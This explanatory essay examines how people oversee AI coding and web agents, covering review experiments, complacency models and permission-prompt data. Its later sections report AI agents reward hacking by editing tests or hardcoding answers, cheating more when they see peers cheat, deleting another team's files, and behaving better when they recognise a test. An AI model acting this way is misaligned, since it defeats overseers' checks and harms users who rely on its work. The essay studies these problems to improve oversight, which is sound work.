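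The first test is generic. It confirms only that the program runs and can add up charges, which was never in doubt. The second is relevant to the task but misses the fault, because the program handles cancellations correctly and its mistake is to treat refunds the same way. Either of the last two tests would reveal the fault. The one with the equal refund is better because the correct total is obviously zero, whereas a hurried tester might accept $50 in the third test without working out the correct total.

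Many participants reran the example that came with the task or asked the agent to "check" its code. Neither is likely to help here, because the supplied example may not include the case that fails, and an agent that misread the requirements may misread them again when it reviews its own work.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| Stage reached | All attempts (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
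|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 9 | 17 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, one in each round, which brings the total to 28.

In 34 of the 43 failures, people never made a relevant check. Of these, 6 involved no extra checking, 23 involved only generic checks, and 5 involved testing a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In the other 9, the evidence was on the screen, but 5 people misunderstood it and 4 did not manage the repair. Most failures therefore happened at an earlier stage than the typical radiologist's miss, which comes after the eyes have reached the nodule.

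That comparison is rough because the stages are based on what people did, not what they looked at. Someone who read the faulty line without recognising the problem, then reran the supplied example, would count as having made only a generic check. The sorting also involved judgement. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the data on people's actions, the two researchers agreed 75% of the time.

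Checking a program well includes choosing tests that can reveal its faults. One participant noticed that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior", tested that behavior and saw the program fail. The published counts combine all skill levels, so they don't show whether advanced programmers chose better tests, understood the results better or were better at fixing the faults.

### What changed in the second round

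Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. This improvement was about as large as the gap between beginners and intermediate programmers.

People made extra checks about equally often in both rounds. In the second round, more of these checks were relevant and more produced revealing evidence, but both increases could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that people became better at recognising the defect. When they had revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 attempts in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

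Some of the improvement probably came from learning that the experiment contained hidden faults. After seeing a failed solution, one participant suspected that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. People who supervise agents at work rarely get feedback this quickly, because a silent defect may go unnoticed for months.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this needs a larger study. Overall, people fixed about two fifths of silent defects, whether these came before or after a visible failure.

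### A larger study in which experience did not help

Another experiment gives less reason to expect experienced people to find more faults. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope developers can review a few assertions instead of all the code an AI system writes, but this works only if developers can tell whether the assertions are right.

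Each participant judged about ten assertions written by a language model, about half of them wrong. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones.

In the most deceptive case, a function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is a single 1. The wrong assertion gave the answer as two 1s, because it left the duplicate in the first list. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion noticed the error.

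Accuracy did not detectably depend on programming experience, Python skill, practice at writing assertions or use of language models. Kaufman and Murali had more than twice as many participants as Dissanayake and colleagues, so their result should count at least as much. The different tasks may explain the disagreement. Judging one line of logic requires careful reasoning about a small problem, whereas the participants with a coding agent had to decide what to test, run the program and repair it, which are abilities that may improve more with practice. The weak trend in the smaller study could also be due to chance.

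Ten other programmers explained their thinking aloud as they judged assertions. They decided 29 times that an assertion was wrong, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. People seem to look for a counterexample mainly after something looks odd, which is little help with a fault that looks normal. Intuition was unreliable too, since 7 of the 12 judgements that involved it were wrong.

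### How experienced programmers read code

Experience does seem to change how people read code, even if it adds little to accuracy. A program often defines a function in one place and uses it in another, so the computer does not run the lines in the order they appear. Busjahn, Bednarik and colleagues found in *Eye Movements in Code Reading* that experts read code less linearly than novices. Experts tend to follow the order in which the program runs, while novices tend to read from top to bottom.

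Skill may be only part of the reason. *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?* (2020) repeated the comparison with 12 novices and 19 intermediate programmers to test whether code layout also matters. According to *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (Peitek, Mucke and colleagues, 2023), layout was the main influence. A study that uses only programs that run from top to bottom could therefore make experts look much like novices.

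Peitek and colleagues recorded the gaze and brain activity of 37 programmers, mostly students, as they read up to 32 short pieces of Java code and worked out what each would produce. Those who gave more correct answers per minute looked at less of the code (a correlation of −0.35) and were less likely to return to a word or symbol they had already read (−0.37). Their fixations were only slightly shorter.

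This looks like selective reading, but the scoring exaggerates the link because someone who reads less finishes sooner, and finishing sooner raises the score even if accuracy stays the same. The code also contained no seeded faults, so the study shows which habits go with understanding a program quickly, and finding faults may require different ones.

Years of programming hardly predicted the scores (0.15). Among the 26 participants who worked as programmers, weekly hours of programming didn't predict them either (0.06), but hours spent reviewing code did (0.47). Reviewing may teach people to read code efficiently, or employers may give reviews to people who already do. Aljehane, Sharif and Maletic (2023), in *Studying Developer Eye Movements to Measure Cognitive Workload and Visual Effort*, did find experience a good indicator of expertise. Compared with experts, novices made more fixations,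 looked for longer and had wider pupils, which are a sign of mental effort. Alebachew and Brown (2024), in *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review*, report that the data covered 207 people.

Experts also read less when exploring a larger program. In *GazePrinter* (2026), experts viewed the fewest lines of an unfamiliar codebase, while novices tended to open as many files as they could. A second group of novices could see where experts had looked. They read the files in a different order but still viewed many more lines than the experts.

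Experts who skip code can miss errors. Peitek and colleagues mention earlier research in which experts overlooked obvious syntax errors (the programming equivalent of spelling mistakes) that novices consistently noticed. Ignoring syntax errors may be sensible because the computer usually reports them, but skipping a familiar-looking line would do more harm if it contained a defect that the computer doesn't report.

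### Longer looks without better reviews

Gaze did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from failed ones in the experiment with silent defects. Across all attempts, people made shorter saccades when they fixed the defect (7.1 degrees of visual angle) than when they missed it (8.4 degrees), which might suggest closer reading. But this difference, like the one in fixation rates, did not hold among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, so it may reflect differences between people more than between success and failure.

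The time people spent was a better sign of whether they had found a fault. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 when they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself, but Kaufman and Murali's participants had nothing to repair and still took longer when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). Finding a fault seems to take longer than overlooking it, although this doesn't show that making everyone work more slowly would help.

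In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, the "AI-generated" label added about 15 seconds to the time reviewers spent on the most complex passage, at 25 lines, and almost none to the time they spent on the simplest ones. Other participants saw the same passages without the label, so differences in the code cannot explain the extra time.

Saccade length did not change, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that the reviews were no more thorough. But saccade length is only a rough measure of thoroughness, because someone can read at the same pace and think harder about each line. The researchers also cite a study in which longer fixations on faulty code were associated with finding more faults, but their own experiment did not count the faults people found.

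The interviews suggest that the label changed what some reviewers looked for. Twenty of the 32 said they used the same standards for all the code, and 12 said they did not. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on faulty logic. Seven reviewers compared the code with the prompt that had supposedly produced it, to check whether it did what the user had asked. This would be a good way to find the missing refunds if the prompt mentioned them.

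Other labels have similar effects. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), Yabesi, Amini and colleagues asked 37 students to review six code changes, each with invented labels for its urgency and its author's seniority. Both labels affected where the students looked, and the students spent more visual effort on changes marked high priority. Neither label had a detectable effect on whether they accepted the code.

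Changing how code appears can also change gaze without improving understanding. In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) had people read programs that appeared either one character at a time or in meaningful chunks. Fixations were longer when the code appeared in chunks, but comprehension scores were almost identical (5.00 and 4.93).

### Confidence after missing a fault

People who miss a fault usually don't suspect that they have. In the experiment with silent defects, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts. After they saw the results of the first round, their confidence in the second was not noticeably better at predicting whether they were right. Kaufman and Murali's participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

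People do seem to know roughly how good they are in general. In Peitek and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of themselves against their peers predicted their scores better than any measure of experience (0.59). Programmers may learn where they stand by comparing themselves with colleagues over the years, yet be unable to tell when a particular review has failed, because a silent defect they missed seems to them like correct code.

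Asking people how thoroughly they checked is somewhat more informative than asking how confident they are. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, thoroughness ratings were almost a point higher, out of 5, for the defect they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves higher ratings did not check more than others, so the ratings are useful mainly for comparing reviews by the same person.

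Explanations can make people more confident without improving their judgement. Adding comments to the assertions did not make Kaufman and Murali's participants more accurate overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5) and less accurate than with a complete comment.

Web agents' traces present the same problem on a larger scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft on how a trace could help people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

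In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

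Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". Developers who judge finished work by the agent's plan run the same risk, because an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the full trace with the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

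| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to two of the 48 judgements made with each display, and it didn't come from catching more faults. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

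The new display may have saved time, but with 12 participants the true effect could be anything from a large saving to a slight delay. Confidence probably rose, though the size of the increase is also uncertain. The three studies did not compare experts with novices, but all the participants had some experience with agents, so the studies show that familiarity with agents is not enough to prevent these mistakes.

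The green ticks in the new display may help explain the misplaced confidence. A tick appeared beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, even when the trace was wrong, so participants who relied on the ticks were relying on the agent's own account of its work.

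## Telling selective looking from complacency

An overseer who skips most of a billing agent's actions may be skilful or just bored, so how much she reads doesn't show whether she is complacent.

Complacency means checking less often than the risk and the cost of checking warrant. To call someone complacent, we therefore need some idea of how much checking was warranted. In general, a check is worth making if

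chance of a fault × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an edit to the refund rule has a 2% chance of being wrong, a careful look would reveal the mistake 80% of the time, and catching it would save $5,000. The look is worth $80 on average. It takes 25 seconds, which costs 50 cents if the overseer earns $72 an hour. An action that only opens a file might have one chance in 10,000 of doing $50 of damage. Checking it is worth less than half a cent, so she should skip it.

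Overseers rarely know these numbers. When they are short of time, spending those 25 seconds on a check also means giving up the chance to find faults elsewhere.

### How often a dial needs a look

For simple instruments, researchers have a more exact standard. The psychologist John Senders took it from a theorem that reconstructing a signal from separate readings requires at least two readings per cycle of the signal's fastest component. If a pointer's fastest back-and-forth swing takes ten seconds, an observer should look at the pointer at least every five seconds.

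*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this in the 1960s. Five students watched four dials with randomly moving pointers and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They practised for an hour a day for 30 days. The faster a pointer moved, the more often they looked at it, and the relation was almost a straight line (correlation 0.98). The line was slightly steeper than the theorem requires.

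The fit was worse when five high-school students watched six dials. The observed rates below come from the line Senders fitted to their results.

| Fastest movement of the pointer (cycles per second) | Looks per second required | Looks per second observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The students looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as necessary, perhaps because they forgot what it had shown. They looked at the fastest dial 0.47 times per second, only half as often as the theorem requires for an observer who sees just the pointer's position. An observer who can also see how fast the pointer is moving needs half as many looks, so by that standard the students' rate was almost exactly right. Whether they were complacent about the fastest dial therefore depends on how much they could learn from one look.

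A pointer close to its limit should be checked again sooner than one far from it, so a fixed schedule is also too simple. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) proposed that people decide when to look again based on what they last saw. Researchers at the time could not record eye movements and pointers together, so the idea remained untested. Eisma and colleagues recorded both with 86 students and found that a pointer's angle and speed each affected how likely the students were to look at it.

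Senders treated every dial as equally important, but Carbonell's model also considered the harm from missing something. Each look at one instrument postpones looks at the others, and the chance that an unwatched instrument has crossed its limit grows with time. The best policy in his model is to look next at the instrument where that chance, multiplied by the harm from missing the crossing, is highest. Expectancy and value play similar roles in the SEEV model of pilots' attention, but SEEV describes where people do look rather than where they should. Under Carbonell's policy, giving every instrument equal attention is a mistake unless they all carry the same risk.

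### When someone misses a fault

In 2000, the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault does not by itself prove complacency. Even a person who looks as often as they should will miss things while they are looking elsewhere. Suppose a display warrants one look every ten seconds, and a warning appears on it for three seconds. An ideal observer would miss the warning about 70% of the time. To show that someone was complacent, an investigator would need evidence that they looked at the display less often than once every ten seconds.

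Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" put blame in the wrong place. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as saying that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) raise a similar concern about AI agents, which is that companies give users a pause button and hold them responsible for the result, but the button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. If the billing overseer could see only the agent's closing message, the missing refunds would be little evidence of how diligent she was.

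Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found complacency among both novices and experts when they had to monitor automation while doing other tasks by hand. They reported that simple practice does not overcome it.

These positions are compatible, because Moray and Inagaki did not deny that people can be complacent. The disagreement is about whether people in such experiments looked less than they should have. Competing tasks make this hard to judge, since someone with more to do should spend less time watching a reliable machine. In an experiment that counts only missed faults, that sensible choice would look like complacency. But Moray and Inagaki's argument does not show that experts get the balance right, and finding complacency in both groups does not show whether experts are less prone to it.

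Reliable automation makes the balance harder to judge. Passi and Singh argue that an agent that nearly always works can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and faults are harder to notice. Checking a better agent less often may still be right. But if the chance of a faulty refund edit fell from 2% to 0.02%, the value of a careful look would fall from $80 to 80 cents. That is still more than the 50 cents the look costs, so an overseer who stopped looking would be complacent. She would also be slow to discover her mistake, because only one such edit in 5,000 would be wrong.

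### Skimming everything or reading a little carefully

Suppose the billing overseer has 1,000 seconds to review the 200 actions. She could spend 5 seconds on each and recognise 40% of the faults, or she could choose 40 actions, spend 25 seconds on each, and recognise 80% of the faults among them. With these invented figures, reviewing only 40 actions catches more faults if those actions contain more than half of all the faults.

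| Share of all faults that lie in the 40 chosen actions | Faults caught by selective looking | Faults caught by exhaustive checking |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 16% | 40% |

If she chose 40 of the 200 actions at random, they would contain about 20% of the faults, and selective looking would be much worse than skimming everything. To match skimming, the actions she reads must be four times as likely to contain a fault as the ones she skips.

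The general condition is short. Let *s* be the share of faults in the chosen actions, *c* the chance of recognising a fault with a careful look, and *q* the chance with a quick look. Selective looking catches *s* × *c* of all the faults and exhaustive checking catches *q*, so selective looking is better when

*s* > *q* / *c*

In the example, the tie is at 50%, which is 40% divided by 80%. If some faults do more damage than others, *s* should be the share of total damage instead of the share of faults.

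Expertise affects all three quantities, and these effects can favour opposite strategies. Knowing where faults tend to occur raises *s*, which favours selective looking. But an expert may also recognise more faults at a glance, which favours skimming everything. If she recognised 70% of faults with a quick look and 90% with a careful one, the actions she chose to check carefully would have to contain at least 78% of the faults for selective looking to catch as many as skimming everything.

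The condition is easier to meet when a quick look reveals almost nothing. If a quick look revealed only 10% of the faults and a careful look 80%, the threshold would be 12.5%, which even 40 actions chosen at random would exceed. Quick looks may often miss most silent defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed a silent defect spent almost eleven minutes on a short program, so five seconds per action would probably reveal few such defects.

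### Random checks of the parts that look safe

The overseer doesn't know *s*, and her experience may mislead her about it. If she reads only the actions that worry her, she will find faults only there, which will seem to confirm that she is looking in the right places. This is a realistic danger, because the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers learn from the particular failures they have seen.

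She can test her judgement by also reading a random sample of the actions she skipped. Suppose she picks 8 of the 160 after each job and gives each one the same careful 25 seconds, which adds 200 seconds to the review. Since she samples one in 20, each fault she finds represents about 20 that she would have found by reading all 160 with the same care.

A single job contains too few faults for her to conclude much, so she counts them over 50 jobs. Suppose she has found 60 faults in the actions she chose to check. The table shows what different results from her 400 random checks would mean.

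| Faults found in the random checks | Estimated number she would find in all skipped actions | Estimated share of faults in her chosen actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 75% |
| 3 | 60 | 50% |
| 12 | 240 | 20% |

She doesn't need to know what fraction of faults she recognises, as long as that fraction is the same for both kinds of action. If she is worse at recognising faults in parts of the program she rarely reads, the estimate will make her choices look better than they are.

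A few random checks are better at exposing bad judgement than confirming good judgement. If she found 12 faults, her chosen actions would probably contain between 13% and 33% of all faults, well below the 50% she needs, and she should change her method. If she found one, the share could be anywhere from about 35% to nearly 100%, so selective looking might still be the worse method. Finding none would be fairly good evidence that the share is at least half.

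The supervisor's checks have to be random. If she picks a few actions that "look boring", she is using the same judgement she is trying to test.

### Does expertise protect against bad AI advice?

An AI system can also direct a person's attention, for example by marking suspicious spots on an X-ray. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's suggestions without looking for evidence against them. It can lead people to miss problems the aid didn't flag or to follow wrong advice. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found this bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. It also reported that training and instructions could not prevent the bias. The review long predates today's AI systems.

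In 2024, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital simulation suite (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*). The doctors examined a mannequin that stood in for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation and could change their doses. The researchers had deliberately made some recommendations unsafe.

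The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. They looked at each explanation 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small study. The doctors also had little reason to study the explanations, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or not.

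Looking longer at bad advice is a good sign, but the doctors' final doses are mixed evidence that they rejected it. Their doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from the unsafe advice than from the safe advice (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute), which suggests they usually rejected the dangerous doses. Their fluid doses were about as far from the unsafe advice as from the safe advice (155 against 171 millilitres an hour). They may have followed some bad advice on fluids, or it may have been closer to what they would have prescribed anyway.

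The doctors' experience in intensive care ranged from two months to 14 years, but too few were senior to tell whether experience helped. The unsafe recommendations were also extreme. A doctor who spots a wildly wrong dose at once might still accept one that is slightly too high, and the researchers expected borderline advice to produce different results.

Asking the doctors which explanations they found useful would have been misleading, because their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at each one.

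Experts can also choose when to consult an AI system. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (2024), recorded dentists looking for tooth decay on X-rays with AI markings they could switch on and off. On average, the dentists first switched the markings on after 44% of the viewing time and kept them on for about a quarter of the total. A dentist who studies the image first can compare the AI's findings with their own opinion, which may offer some protection against bad advice.

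The dentists took longer when the AI was available (a median of 109 seconds against 87), although this difference could be due to chance. Their eyes also moved from the AI's list of findings to the X-ray 912 times in total, compared with 131 when the list was empty. These detours might disrupt an expert's practised search, but they might also be the dentists comparing each finding with the image, as a careful overseer should. Castner and colleagues were studying how easy the software was to use, so their results can't show whether the dentists would have caught wrong advice.

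According to Castner and colleagues, some studies have found that AI support makes radiologists' diagnoses faster and more accurate, while others have found that it offers little help or even hinders experts. Here too, whether a radiologist should concentrate on the spots the AI marks depends on how many of the abnormalities it marks. Looking mainly at those spots can save time and catch more abnormalities if the AI marks most of them, but if many lie elsewhere, the radiologist will miss them however carefully she examines each marked spot.

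Other overseers look at little because supervising is mentally demanding. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box accepting advertising. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of these traps, but it took mental effort and narrowed people's attention. They were working hard, so it would be wrong to call them complacent, but they were not necessarily choosing well where to look. The pilot who concentrated on altitude for 22 seconds while the aircraft drifted sideways had much the same problem. Telling such people to be more vigilant would probably do little good, but giving them less to watch might help.

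### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. It thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click through without reading. That may be right, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless.

Suppose 30 of every 1,000 prompts deserve a refusal. A perfect overseer would refuse those 30 and approve the other 97%. Someone who refused 30 prompts at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only about one of the 30 bad ones. If only 5 prompts in 1,000 deserved a refusal, a 97% approval rate would mean people were refusing too often. To judge the users, we need to know which prompts they refused.

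Their settings are slightly more revealing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Such a rule can be a good form of selective looking, since nobody needs to approve listing a folder hundreds of times. But most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same. A rule that broad doesn't separate risky actions from safe ones, though it might still be reasonable for someone running the agent on a disposable machine.

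An experiment in the same report is much better evidence, because the right answer was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

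Some decline in checking would be reasonable, since 50 harmless prompts are evidence that the next one will be harmless. But reading a command takes a few seconds, and a destructive one could destroy days of work. On an important machine, a refusal rate of 5% would be hard to defend as selective looking.

The testers, however, worked in a test environment, away from their own code, so a bad command would have done them little harm. People may be more careful with their own projects, where they could catch well over 13.6% of bad commands. Anthropic did not break down the results by experience, so they don't show whether experts would have caught more. The company was also making the case for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

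Human review added almost nothing to that check. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of them.

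## Does the evidence carry over to AI agents?

Studies of overseers are too few and too short to show what years of practice do to a person's attention. Predictions about expert overseers therefore lean on chess, radiology and piloting, by an inference with four premises:

1. Experts in the older fields look selectively.
2. They can do so because they have learned regularities in what they look at.
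3. Agents' faults also follow regularities that a person can learn.
4. Overseers get the feedback they need to learn them.

If all four are true, expert overseers should come to look selectively and catch more faults by doing so.

Experts in the older fields look selectively, though the evidence is less consistent in medicine. The best evidence that this skill relies on learned patterns comes from scrambled chessboards, where experts take in no more squares at a time than beginners. Whether the findings carry over to AI agents therefore depends a lot on whether agents' faults follow patterns that people can learn.

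### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Gary Klein admired what experienced professionals could do, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented their mistakes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed about when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They concluded that the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn those regularities. Learning them takes long practice with quick, clear feedback.

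A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose hands they played well, but good play reliably improves their chances. An online explainer, *Expertise*, counts both poker and chess as regular. It puts the stock market at the other extreme, because share prices should already reflect any public information that could help predict them.

Fire commanders and nurses are among the successes. Klein found that commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would unfold, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how.

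Kahneman's own early work is among the failures. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate. Feedback could not make him skilled, presumably because the tests and interviews gave few signs of how a candidate would later perform.

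Autopilots have the opposite problem. They follow fixed rules, so their behaviour is regular, but pilots can misunderstand a mode for years because they get little feedback about it.

### Do agents' faults follow a pattern?

Some faults recur from one model to the next. The best documented is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents tasks in which they could easily write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. Ten months later, after many new models had come out, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described much the same tricks. An overseer who learned in 2025 to look for edited tests would still benefit from doing so.

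An agent's circumstances can also suggest where to look for cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers and found that some models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that cheating spreads. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A supervisor who finds one agent cheating therefore has good reason to look next at the agents that could see it.

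But the same experiments suggest that an overseer's expectations can be wrong. Someone who knew these agents only from their solitary work would badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team. When agents could see an empty record of their teammates' work, 33% cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.

The list of recurring faults is also biased towards those that somebody detected. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. If they do, overseers will have the least experience with hard-to-detect cheating, where they need it most.

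### How much changes with a new model

Human anatomy stays the same throughout a radiologist's career, but a company may replace its agent's model every few months. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, shows how different models can be. It reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The selection below also includes rates from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

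| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If these rates held in her own work, an overseer who was used to Claude Opus 5 would expect cheating in about one run in seven. After an upgrade to Opus 5.5, the rate would fall to about one in 24, and she might reasonably check less. If her company then switched to Grok 4.7, checking so little would be dangerous, because half the runs would involve cheating. Switching to a model that cheats less also carries a risk, because people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

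The rates are less precise than they look in the table. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also cover only one kind of fault, cheating. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that undermined the goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using. The billing agent that ignored refunds would not count, because it misunderstood the rule. A model that seldom cheats may still make many mistakes of that kind.

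The rates also don't measure how often an agent will cheat in someone's daily work. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the tasks to measure cheating, so the tasks probably offer more opportunities for it than most real jobs do, even though Gray Swan describes them as ordinary. Results also vary between tests. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in the table, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in roughly 30%.

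An average cheating rate can also hide a pattern that would help an overseer. A rate of 4% could come from an agent that always cheats in one scenario out of 25, or from one that cheats occasionally in all of them. In the first case, the overseer could learn to watch the risky kind of task, but evenly spread cheating would give her no reason to watch one kind more than another. On peralice's benchmark, most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two kinds of task.

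The same post shows how quickly knowledge of models goes out of date. Its author had recently written that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested. Four days later, results from Fable 5.2 contradicted this. On one task, adding a line saying the task was part of a test cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). These are tentative results from a couple of days' work, but they are another reason for caution about test scores, because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than in real work.

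Subject expertise remains useful when the AI model changes. A refund lowers the balance whichever model writes the code, and in the experiment with silent defects, stronger programmers fixed more of them. An overseer who knows the subject can also better decide where to look, because she knows which mistakes would be serious. In terms of the SEEV model of pilots' attention, a new AI model can make her expectancy (where she expects faults) wrong, but the value of checking the refund rule stays the same.

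### Learning from faults that nobody reports

An overseer may not learn of a silent defect until a customer complains months later. By then, the overseer may be using a different model and may have forgotten what she checked.

She may also find too few faults to learn from. A chess player can learn from two or three games in an afternoon, but she may need three months to find that many silent defects. Suppose she reviews five jobs a day, one job in 50 contains a silent defect, and her company changes models every three months. In 60 working days she reviews 300 jobs, which contain six silent defects. If she fixes 39% of them, as people did in the experiment, she has two or three to learn from before the model changes.

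Her experience will also over-represent faults that are easy to notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An automated classifier put 43.4% of them under overeagerness, 17.2% under destructive actions, and only 1.2% under tampering with tests. Tampering may be that rare, but it may also be under-reported, because a weakened test makes everything look fine and is harder to notice than a deleted database.

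Companies can deliberately supply some of the missing feedback. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) placed detectable shortcuts in coding tasks so that software could reliably identify the agents that took them. Efroni built it to measure models, but an overseer could use the same method to learn within minutes whether she had missed a cheat. However, she would get feedback only on the kinds of fault that someone had thought to include, and practice at finding one kind may not prepare her for another, as with the radiologists who missed a breast mass while looking for lung nodules.

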